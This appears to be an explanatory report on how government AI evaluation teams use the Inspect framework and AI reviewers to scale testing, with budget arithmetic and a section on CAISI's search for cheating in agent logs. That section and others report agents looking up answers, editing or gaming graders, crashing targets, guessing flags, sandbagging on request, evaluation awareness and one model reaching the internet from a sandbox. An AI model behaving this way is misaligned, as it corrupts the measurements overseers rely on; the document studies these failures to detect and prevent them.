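# AI tools as a multiplier for small government evaluation teams

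## Government evaluation teams and the work they have to do

Government evaluation teams are small groups of engineers and scientists who test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, on behalf of a state. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a company's network or whether its built-in refusals hold up against a determined user. The teams report their findings to ministers and officials, and often to the model's developer.

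These teams have begun to use software and other AI models to score answers, read logs and write test code. The multiplier is the factor by which such tools increase the amount of sound evaluation work that a team of fixed size can do. It depends on who is on the teams and how they spend their time.

### The three main teams

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It has grown to over 100 technical staff, according to its website and the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. In July 2026 a new government dissolved DSIT, and a minister told the House of Lords that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

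Published counts of these teams are easy to misread because some cover only technical staff and others cover everyone. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, gives AISI "roughly 100 employees", which is unlikely to be exact if more than 100 of its staff are technical. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assumes that such bodies have one leader, briefer or other support worker for every six to ten technical staff. At that ratio, a team with 100 technical staff would employ 110 to 117 people in total. The technical count matters more here because technical staff build, run and interpret the tests.

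AISI's funding is harder to determine. The same New York Times article reports £360 million in government backing but doesn't state the period it covers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, reports that the American team's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies AISI receives roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year. At that rate, the £360 million would cover about six years.

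The American team is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By the end of September 2026 it had been renamed again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but most documents about its work still use CAISI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Other totals use a different base. IFP's total of about $15 million includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a base of $11 million and requests $27 million for 2027. In June, while the request was still before Congress, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates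 and Szakal, 2026) put the requested amount at $28 million.

These budget papers don't include a comparable headcount for CAISI. NIST counts 93 posts in fiscal 2026 for its whole AI programme, of which CAISI is one part. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. As a rough upper bound, $10 million would therefore pay for 28 people and $15 million for about 42, with nothing left for computing. NIST wants 34 more posts, 29 of them technical judging by their titles, which could well double the centre's size. As of 30 September 2026, none of the six teams listed in NIST's *Careers at CAISI* was hiring.

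The AI safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office does this work in Brussels. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the unit has somewhere between twenty-odd and forty-odd technical staff. The office's 140 is not comparable with AISI's 100, because it covers all staff and AISI's figure covers only technical staff. Virkkunen's reply, as reported, did not include a budget for the unit.

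### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and a government wants to know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack without human help.

The team first has to get access to the model. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. For other models, the team needs the developer's cooperation, which the UK and the US obtain through voluntary agreements and which the EU has been able to compel since August 2026. The kind of access also matters. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or absent safeguards, because evaluators learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have carried out the request. Negotiating access takes judgement, and very little of the work repeats from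 one test to the next.

Next, the team turns its concern into tasks a model can attempt. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes several kinds. Some are question sets that software can mark. Others are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Longer written tasks ask for something like a laboratory protocol, and simulated computer networks let a model attempt an attack from start to finish. The team also needs human scores for comparison. Experts scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and without those figures nobody could say whether a model's score of 60% would be alarming. Designing tasks depends almost entirely on judgement, because a badly aimed task measures the wrong thing however often the team runs it.

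IFP expects that a test suite can run for many years before it needs a major update, but that looks optimistic for at least some subjects. Models passed AISI's expert baseline for open-ended biology questions in 2024, and by late 2025 the best exceeded the expert scores by up to 60%. Evaluators learn less each year from a test that every new model does well on, so they have to repeat some of the design work.

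To test whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack, engineers run it as an agent, which works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or web browser. To do this safely, they build a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. For this evaluation, it has to contain an imitation company with machines, accounts and weaknesses to exploit. One AISI simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Engineers can reuse much of what they built for earlier tests, and Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, supplies many common parts. But deciding what the agent may access, and making sure it can access nothing else, is not routine.

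The team then runs the model many times. AISI usually makes ten attempts at each task for each model, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Launching and supervising the runs is among the most repetitive parts of the work. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and helps it break a problem into pieces. On SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up rather than a weak model, so somebody has to try several set-ups before the team can trust the score. In tests of behaviour rather than skill, a second AI model, called an auditor, may run the session by playing the user, the tools or the surroundings.

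Scoring is easy when the task is to find a hidden piece of text, because the agent either produces it or does not. Written protocols are harder to score, so AISI uses an AI judge, a model that scores another model's answer or performance. The judge combines two grading models and gives each protocol one to ten points, where a score below five means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AISI also had selected protocols tested in a laboratory to check whether the scores matched how well the protocols worked. Applying a marking scheme to thousands of answers is repetitive work, unlike writing the scheme or deciding when to trust the judge.

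A score alone can mislead in either direction, so evaluators also read the transcript, the full record of a run's instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. According to IFP, they must "comb through hundreds of pages" of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it reached its answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. An AI reviewer, a model that reads transcripts to find cheating, faults or other notable behaviour, can take the first pass. This stage mixes the two sorts of work more thoroughly than any other, because the reader has to get through many dull pages and recognise the rare one that matters.

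The team must next interpret the scores to make a claim about danger. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its results may generally understate what models can do at their best. It has also found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to. A model may also recognize or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves well for that reason, it may behave differently in ordinary use. The team therefore has to judge how much weight a clean result deserves, without a marking scheme that can decide this for them.

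The last stage is the report. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI group that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies receive the findings, try to fix the problems and report back. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI published test results within six days. Much of AISI's other research goes only to certain government agencies and companies. CAISI writes briefings and memos for officials and convenes a group of security experts from across government, but ABC News reported that by November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research. In each case, the teams have to judge what to tell whom, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability can also serve as instructions.

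AI research assistants are agents that do evaluators' own work, such as writing code, building tests or analysing results, and they are not limited to one stage of an evaluation. Because of them, the share of an evaluation that can be automated is not fixed, and it may grow to include tasks that now seem to require human judgement.

### How the load grows

AISI has tested more than 30 frontier models since late 2023, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that remained unreleased. These counts are not comparable because one model can undergo several evaluations. Both teams have to work to the companies' schedules. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said that twelve months amounts to three generations of frontier models when he questioned the government about AISI's move.

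The number of subjects has also grown. AISI tests models in six areas: cyber skills, chemistry and biology, the ability to work autonomously, abilities that could help a model escape human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. If it spread 100 technical people evenly across them, each area would get sixteen or seventeen. CAISI divides a staff perhaps a third as large among six teams, which have seventeen assignments under the US government's AI Action Plan, including voluntary standards and the analysis of foreign competitors.

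Even the simplest tests produce many answers to mark. AISI's biology and chemistry question sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions. At ten attempts per question, a single model produces over 5,600 answers across the two sets. If we assume a specialist spends five minutes on each answer, marking these two sets, which fall within one of six areas, would take almost twelve working weeks.

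Agents make the problem worse because their tasks keep getting longer. In early 2023, the only cyber tasks models could finish alone were those that take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, models could finish tasks that take an expert more than an hour, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling at least every eight months. In spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed the 20-hour network attack. Transcripts may not grow in exact proportion to task length, but an agent that works through 32 steps leaves far more to read than one that answers a question, and the team has to review ten attempts.

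NIST's budget request gives a rough idea of what it would cost to keep up by hiring alone. CAISI expects to publish four rapid-testing reports on frontier models in 2027, or eight if it gets another $16 million and 34 more posts.

### The arithmetic of a multiplier

Let the staff effort in one evaluation, done without the tools, equal 1. Suppose that tools speed up a share p of this effort by a factor of s, and that checking the tools' work costs an additional share r of the original effort. The new effort has three parts: the untouched work, 1 − p; the accelerated work, p/s; and the checking, r. A team of fixed size can then complete more evaluations by the factor

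multiplier = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + r)

Without r, this is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

If an evaluation needs 100 person-days and tools can do 70 of them ten times faster, those 70 days shrink to 7 and the total falls to 37, so the team can do about 2.7 times as much. If checking the tools' output takes 10 days, the total rises to 47 and the multiplier falls to about 2.1. Even infinitely fast tools that needed no checking would leave the other 30 days of work, which caps the multiplier at about 3.3. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which varies the share of work that tools can do.

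| Share of work sped up (p) | Ten times faster, no checking | Ten times faster, checking costs 0.1 | Unlimited speed, no checking | Unlimited speed, checking costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Making the tools faster soon stops helping much. With p at 0.7 and r at 0.1, raising the speed-up from ten to a hundred lifts the multiplier from 2.1 to about 2.5. Halving the checking time while keeping the tenfold speed-up lifts it nearly as much, to 2.4. If r reached 0.63 at that speed-up, checking would cancel the tools' entire gain. And r is probably not fixed, because an AI reviewer that flags more suspicious transcripts gives people more to check.

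A multiplier of 2.1 would roughly double a team's output. NIST hopes to get the same increase in CAISI's published reports by adding 34 posts. But if the reading load doubled every eight months, along with the length of cyber tasks, the team would soon fall behind.

The cases therefore have to show how large the multiplier is in real evaluation work, using real values of p, s and r instead of invented ones. They also have to show how the multiplier affects the state's independence when the companies under test also make the models that score the answers, read the transcripts and write the code. The two questions are connected through r. A team that stops checking reduces r to zero and appears more productive, but it then has no way to tell whether a company's model judges that company's other models fairly.

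## Inspect, the UK's shared testing framework

Inspect is a free software library for writing, running and scoring tests of AI models. AISI built it for its own evaluations and released it to the public on 10 May 2024. It was the first AI safety testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* lists the library's licence as MIT, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the code.

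JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, recalled wanting governments, researchers and AI companies to work together on testing in UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The companies whose models AISI tests were therefore among the intended users from the start. Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, now develops Inspect jointly with AISI.

Most of Inspect is ordinary software without AI. It can multiply a small team's work only by sparing engineers from rewriting the same code for every test and model.

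### One task from definition to score

UK AISI's documentation for *Inspect* includes a small capture-the-flag test written in about two dozen lines of code, plus a helper that loads the challenges. The test gives a model access to a Linux machine, where it has to find a piece of hidden text, called the flag.

The test begins with a dataset. Each entry, called a sample, contains the text of one challenge, the files it needs, and the correct flag. An engineer can add a challenge by adding a sample, without changing the rest of the code.

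The next component is the solver, Inspect's name for whatever produces an answer. In a quiz, the solver can be a single call to the model. Here it is `react`, an agent included with Inspect that runs a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. The engineer gives the agent two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code, and a short instruction to explore the system and submit the flag.

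If the model asks to list the files in a folder, Inspect runs that command in the sandbox and returns the output to the model. The sandbox in this case is a Docker container, a sealed-off set of programs and files on a larger machine. Inspect and the model both run outside the container, the model usually on its developer's servers. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* recommends this separation for any tool that executes arbitrary code, because nobody can know in advance what commands an agent will issue.

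The loop ends when the model submits the right flag, uses up its three attempts or reaches a cap of 30 messages. To keep a stuck agent from running up a bill for hours, engineers can also cap the time, the cost or the number of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

A scorer then marks the result. This test uses one called `includes`, which passes the attempt if the flag appears in the submitted answer. An agent that found the flag in a forgotten file would therefore pass, as would one that broke into the system. For free-text answers, Inspect can call an AI judge instead. In the documentation's example, a short quiz on computer security, the model under test marks its own answers by default, so a government team that wants an independent mark has to name another model.

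Inspect logs the full transcript and score of every sample, and people can read the logs in a web browser. Inspect Scout, an AI reviewer from Meridian Labs, works on the same logs. Inspect also has a "human agent" option, which UK AISI uses to let people attempt computing tasks in place of a model. This helps teams collect the human scores they need for comparison.

### Testing a second model

To run the same test on another company's model, an engineer installs that company's software package, adds an access key and changes one option in the command, for example from `openai/gpt-6-luna` to `anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6`. The dataset, agent, tools, sandbox, scorer and log format stay the same. Inspect supports more than 20 model providers, as well as open-weight models running on a team's own hardware.

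The team therefore does the design and engineering only once. Suppose, as an invented example, that building a test takes 20 person-days, and that running it on one model and reading the transcripts takes two. Testing 30 models would then take 80 person-days, 60 of them spent on running and reading. A framework like Inspect can save little more work once the test is built, because most of the remaining effort goes into reading transcripts.

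Running identical questions on both models also makes the comparison more precise. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, set out the method they used as maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests built on Inspect. For each of N questions, they subtract one model's score from the other's. The standard error of the average difference is then

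SE = SD / √N

where SD is the standard deviation of those differences. Consider 100 questions on which model A gets 60 right and model B gets 50. If an analyst treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, the gap is 10 points with a 95% margin of about 14 either way, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose that both models got the same 45 questions right, A alone got another 15 and B alone another 5. The paired method gives the same gap with a margin of about 9, which rules out zero. The team has learned more from the same runs without any extra work from its staff.

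The maintainers also have a rule for how often to repeat each question. They run 100 questions ten times each, then measure the variance in scores between runs of the same question and the variance in average scores between questions. They choose a number of repeats, K, large enough that the first variance divided by K is far smaller than the second. Further repeats cost money and add little precision.

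A test that is easy to rerun on a second model can still be a poor test of that model. Abbas and colleagues left models untuned for consistency, while acknowledging that even this may favour some of them. That choice is reasonable for a ranking but less suitable for a government that wants to know the worst a model could do. Finding that out still requires skilled people to tune the set-up for each model.

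### What AISI and its partners have added

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a handful of examples. Later that year, AISI announced it as a separate project with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). AISI now advertises more than 200 ready-made tests. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* counts over 120 implementations containing over 200 tasks, so some of the 200 are variants of one another. The tests cover subjects including coding, cybersecurity, mathematics and the strength of safeguards.

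Volunteers wrote many of the tests available in Inspect. Abbas and colleagues describe five-week cohorts in which one technical manager oversees five to ten engineers. Each engineer picks a published test, writes a plan, rebuilds the test in Inspect and has a peer try it out. The engineer then runs frontier models on it and compares the scores with the published ones. Engineers investigate any gap of more than 5%. Such gaps are fairly common because the original researchers tend to leave out settings such as the exact model version. To limit costs, many engineers check only a random sample of the questions, at a maximum of $100 or 10–20% of the data. They could easily miss a fault that affects a few rare questions.

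UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three sandbox plugins that AISI released as a set in August 2025. Docker Compose is the simplest and handles tests that need several containers. Kubernetes starts and stops containers automatically as demand changes, which suits large or complicated environments. Proxmox gives each test a full virtual machine, a stronger barrier for the riskiest work. A written protocol helps teams choose between the plugins based on three kinds of isolation: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the model can reach over the network.

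Other teams cannot always use these plugins without changes. AISI designed the Kubernetes plugin for its own computers, and UK AISI's *inspect-k8s-sandbox 0.4.0* (2026) says other organisations may have to adapt it.

The Engineering Playbook followed in June 2026. It documents the rest of what AISI spent two years building, with links to the code where AISI has published it, and divides the work into five layers:

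| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | The framework for writing and running tests |
| Isolate | Sandboxes, with containment matched to the risk |
| Connect | A checkpoint between researchers and the companies' models, which records calls and controls spending |
| Run | The researcher's own machine, data and computing |
| Scale | Supercomputer hosting for the largest open-weight models |

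Connect and Run may be the most useful layers for a new institute. Every serious team needs them, and AISI says most teams build this kind of infrastructure from scratch because hardly anyone documents it. The playbook invites other organisations to copy the whole design and build "their own AISI".

### Evidence of use and evidence of time saved

Inspect is widely used, and more than 240 people have contributed to its code. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists governments, companies and academics among the users of AISI's tools. AISI helped CAISI adopt the sandbox plugins. A member of AISI's technical staff also reported that CAISI built its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, from the public copy in Inspect Evals. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has built its own cloud testing platform on Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock, an engineer at METR, called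 Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave the most detailed account of a decision to switch to Inspect. It had already run tens of thousands of samples with its own framework. After a three-month trial, it decided to build all new evaluations in Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the drawbacks as less control over the design, possibly weeks of work to move old tests across, and new bugs to find. Apollo expected the benefits to outweigh the effort of switching.

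AISI's playbook announcement quotes Apollo as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Apollo's original sentence was about features it expected Inspect to add in the future, such as secure sandboxes. The quote is therefore a plausible forecast by experienced engineers rather than a measured saving. Apollo did not report afterwards how many months it had saved.

The other evidence is similar. When UK AISI introduced Inspect Cyber, an extension for hacking tests, it argued that development time "balloons" when every team has to write its own set-up code, but gave no figure. In autumn 2025, AISI researchers wrote glowing testimonials for Inspect Evals at the request of maintainers who were raising money. Sid Black of AISI's White Box Evaluation Team wrote that the collection let the team run a much wider range of evaluations than it otherwise could have. If that is typical,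 some of the gain is extra testing, which would not show up as hours saved.

Neither AISI nor any of these adopters seems to have published a measurement of the staff time that Inspect saves. A simple trial could measure it by having two engineers of similar experience build the same test, one with Inspect and one without, and comparing how many days each takes.

In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, the maintainers of Inspect Evals priced about three full-time posts for its upkeep at £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year. That is about 0.6% of AISI's estimated annual budget. At IFP's figure of $350,000 for a technical employee, the collection would cover its upkeep if it saved its users the work of about 1.4 people in total. It probably does, since its users include staff at AISI, CAISI and METR, though this estimate leaves out the volunteers' time.

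### Who checks the shared code

A team that adopts a shared test saves the days it would have spent building its own, minus the days it spends checking the shared code. It saves nearly all of the building time if it trusts the code completely, but may save very little if it checks every line.

In September 2025, six people at AISI and two at CAISI gave the maintainers detailed feedback. One complaint was that users didn't trust the test implementations, so they ran their own checks and duplicated one another's work. Their distrust was justified, because some tests crashed, and others kept running with badly configured tools or didn't detect that a model had cheated. These silent failures are worse than crashes because the team still gets a score.

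More maintainers could have done the checking once for everybody, but there was little money to pay them. The existing maintainers had asked AISI to fund 3.0 full-time posts, up from 1.5, but the new contract paid for 1.2. They expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time they needed just to answer bug reports and review outside contributions promptly. Donors on Manifund then supplied the missing $50,000. It is odd that software two governments used to test frontier models depended on such a small appeal.

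Outside labour is one of the best arguments for an open framework. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, one grant-funded programmer reported 56 accepted changes in seven months, 28 of them to Inspect itself and 25 to Inspect Evals. UK AISI also lists extensions from other organisations, including sandboxes and analysis tools from Meridian Labs, Transluce and Fulcrum Research. AISI would have needed more staff to write all this alone, though a maintainer still has to spend time reviewing each contribution.

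Since 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals has accepted no new test code. Test writers now keep each test in their own repository and submit a short file that adds it to a public register. The maintainers said they made the change because tests in a single package kept needing conflicting versions of other software, and because thorough checks on every submission caused too much delay. Checks on registered tests are now fairly minimal, and most of them inform users without blocking a submission. By September, the London nonprofit that now maintains the collection accepted changes to existing code only from people it had approved in advance, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). The register makes it easier to publish a test but leaves more of the checking to each team that uses one, so c has probably gone up for the newest tests.

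### When everyone runs the same test

Shared code makes it easier to compare results between teams, but the teams also need to match their settings and scoring criteria, as UK AISI notes in its account of guidance for evaluators. They also need to use the same version of the test. In February 2026 the maintainers raised the time limit for each sample in MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, to six minutes. A newer model tested after the change might score higher only because it had more time. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that each test has a version number, and a change in its first part alerts users that scores may no longer be comparable. To compare models across such a change, a team must run the old models on the new version or the new models on the old one, which can be expensive for tests of agents.

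A bug in shared code can affect every team that uses it. CyberGym tests whether agents can produce a "proof of concept", an input that triggers a known weakness in a piece of software. On 3 April 2026 the maintainers fixed a bug that had made the test check the wrong proof of concept. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* now warns that "results from previous versions are invalid". Two institutes that had both used the earlier version would have made the same mistake, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Abbas and colleagues warned in 2025 that central collections could become "single points of failure" or create "evaluation monocultures" that overlook important abilities.

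Private code has bugs too, and fewer people can find them. The CyberGym maintainers published their correction, so any user could see which results to discard, and outsiders could read the code to confirm the fix. A team working alone might never have noticed the error. Open code is therefore a good answer to the objection about shared bugs, provided somebody reads it. It doesn't replace independent confirmation, which requires at least one team to build its own version of an important test and give up the saving from sharing.

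Shared tools also leave each team responsible for its own set-up. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the firm Frontier Security blamed a leaky sandbox when a model reached the public internet during an Inspect-based test, while AISI replied that users must configure the containment themselves. The instructions could be clearer, since one passage of Inspect Evals' *Cybench* gives the default sandbox as Kubernetes, which can filter network traffic, while two others give it as Docker, which has unrestricted network access in this test. However, users who choose Docker must set an option acknowledging the risk before the test will run.

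### Public tests and private ones

Anyone can read a public test, including the companies whose models it measures. Its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has memorized them. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test, as CAISI found in its own logs.

Both institutes therefore keep some tests private. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that AISI published 18 scenarios from a test of whether agents can escape their sandboxes and kept a private set for its own evaluations. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known software weaknesses, and CAISI uses a non-public version that combines some of the public tasks with private ones. These private tests can still run on shared software. The agent loop, the sandbox and the log contain no answers, so a team can publish them with little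 risk to its tests.

This arrangement limits how much work sharing can save. Tests of the most dangerous abilities are among the hardest to design, and governments have the strongest reasons to keep them secret. Each institute has to write and check these tests itself or share them with a few trusted partners, and volunteers can't help. Abbas and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was no standard way to give outside evaluators access to private test sets without risking a leak, and proposed a central, trusted system for doing so.

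Even when the test questions are secret, a developer can study Inspect's standard instructions, tool names and agent loop, and could train a model to do well in that setting. A model might also learn to recognise the setting and behave better in it. People who work for developers have also helped with evaluation work. Abbas and colleagues thanked an Anthropic researcher for advice on statistics, and one engineer on the Inspect Evals team in 2025 was also a contractor for Anthropic. None of this is evidence that a company has tuned a model to Inspect, and because the code is open, anybody can check whether a contributor has made a test easier.

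Teams can also make their tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use by rewriting the standard instructions, renaming the tools or replacing `react` with a commercial agent such as Claude Code. These changes take staff time and make results harder to compare with those of teams that kept the defaults. A team also cannot keep its questions entirely secret from a company whose model runs only on the company's own servers, because it has to send them there to run the test and rely on the company not to keep them.

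## The US centre's AI reviewers and the search for cheating in test logs

Even when evaluators keep a test's questions secret, an agent can find the answers during the test or satisfy the scoring software without doing the task. Its pass rate, the share of attempts scored as correct, then measures something other than the skill the evaluators meant to test.

Hamin and Edelman, two researchers at CAISI, described this problem in December 2025 after searching the centre's logs. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. In what they call solution contamination, an agent finds information that reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In grader gaming, it gets credit without doing the intended task, for example by disabling a check in a program instead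 of fixing the fault that the check detects. A model can do either without intending to deceive or even breaking a rule. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its instructions for Cybench had never forbidden looking up the answers.

The way evaluators treat cheating can change a score more than twentyfold. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR calculated three estimates from the same set of runs. Counting the model's cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

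### How CAISI's reviewers read a transcript

CAISI had tested too many models on too many benchmarks to look for cheating by reading every transcript, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). If a transcript takes 20 minutes to read, 10,000 of them would take one person about 83 working weeks. Spot checks take much less time but work badly for rare behaviour. If 0.3% of transcripts contain a cheat, someone who reads 200 at random has a 55% chance of seeing none.

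CAISI therefore built a system of AI reviewers with Inspect and ran it on logs it had collected for other purposes. Each reviewer model receives one long prompt that begins with a rubric for the test. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that test and adds an "other" category for anything new. Every entry has specific examples of what to include and exclude. For a hacking challenge, an entry might count reading a published solution as cheating, but not consulting a programming language's manual. The reviewer can add a separate flag if the cheating led directly to a successful result.

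The reviewer is given the rubric, then the transcript, the original score and the intended solution, such as the official code fix for a SWE-bench task or a write-up of a Cybench challenge. Early reviewers had trouble telling from the transcript alone whether the agent had succeeded. They also raised false alarms on hacking challenges, because designers hide flags in so many ways that a legitimate discovery can look suspicious. CAISI found that its reviewers became significantly more reliable once they had the score and could compare the agent's route with the intended one.

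Three different models review each transcript. For each kind of cheating it detects, a model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a written justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can go straight to the evidence. The system then combines the three scores, and CAISI counted only detections with an average confidence of 5 or more in its published results. CAISI does not name the three models in its description of the tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them reviewed agents made by its own developer.

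### What the search found and what people still did

CAISI's staff wrote the rubrics and kept revising them. They deliberately started with "overzealous" reviewers, which might flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. A false alarm wastes some reading time, but nobody ever reads a cheat that the first pass overlooks. Staff went through the flagged cases by hand and saved their verdicts, which they could use to check later versions of the system. Where the three reviewers disagreed, they looked for an unclear rule in the rubric. They also confirmed by hand every successful cheat behind the rates that Hamin and Edelman published:

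| Test | How agents cheated | Attempts that succeeded through cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code that already contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Knocked out the target server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

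These rates are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also based on very few transcripts of cheating. CAISI found four successful cheats on Cybench, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its older o3. On SWE-bench Verified, it found two successful code lookups, both by o3, and five cases in which a model passed the tests without a real fix. All five came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which made 498 attempts, so cheating raised that model's score by one percentage point, well above the average of 0.2%. One point could easily change the order of two models with similar scores.

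The higher rate on CVE-Bench probably reflects the test more than the models. The benchmark had only 15 tasks, several of which had loopholes, and different models from OpenAI and Anthropic found the same loopholes.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but it never worked. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests used to score them, but the scoring system restores the original tests first. These defences partly explain why cheating rarely succeeded.

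CAISI's staff had to do a good deal of design work in response to the findings. They decided to run coding tests entirely offline, and to limit agents in cyber tests to installing software packages and visiting approved websites. Real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model can do. Staff also rewrote the rules given to agents. The old CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up more information about a weakness, although human researchers routinely download the affected software's source code. The new instructions allow that but forbid looking up ready-made attacks, and they warn that an agent will fail if it crashes the server by an unrelated method. Clearer rules also reduced the AI reviewers' false alarms, so some of this work should save staff time in later rounds.

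### False alarms and the value of a second opinion

When cheating is rare, most of even a good reviewer's flags can be false. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain a cheat, and a reviewer catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest transcripts (both rates are invented). It would find 27 of the 30 cheats but also flag about 199 of the 9,970 honest transcripts. It would judge about 98% of all transcripts correctly, but only 12% of its 226 flags would be real cheats.

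The same reviewer would look far better on a test like CVE-Bench. If 4.8% of the 10,000 transcripts contained a cheat, it would correctly flag 432 and raise about 190 false alarms, so 69% of its flags would be real. A reviewer's accuracy on one test is therefore a poor guide to how much human checking it will need on another.

Now suppose that three reviewers with these error rates vote, and the system flags a transcript only if at least two agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of catching a cheat is

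3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

and the chance of flagging an honest transcript is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

By voting, the reviewers find about 29 of the 30 cheats and raise about 12 false alarms. One reviewer's stray mistake no longer changes the result, because a second reviewer rarely makes the same mistake on the same transcript.

But if all three reviewers always make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing. Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. The third row of the table assumes that all three give the same answer on a random half of the transcripts and err independently on the rest.

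| Method | Cheats found | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 27 | 199 | 12% |
| Two-of-three vote, independent errors | 29 | 12 | 71% |
| Two-of-three vote, errors shared on half the transcripts | 28 | 106 | 21% |
| Two-of-three vote, all errors shared | 27 | 199 | 12% |

Most of the benefit is gone by the third row. CAISI's use of three different models is sensible for this reason, but studies of AI judges have found that different models often make the same errors.

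The vote simplifies CAISI's method, which averages the reviewers' scores and so takes account of how confident each reviewer is. Scores of 10, 3 and 2 average exactly 5, so CAISI would report the case even though only one reviewer was convinced. Scores of 6, 6 and 1 average 4.3, so CAISI would not report the case even though two of the three reviewers leaned towards a finding of cheating. Averaging, like voting, does not correct errors that reviewers share, because if all three confidently make the same mistake, the average will be wrong too.

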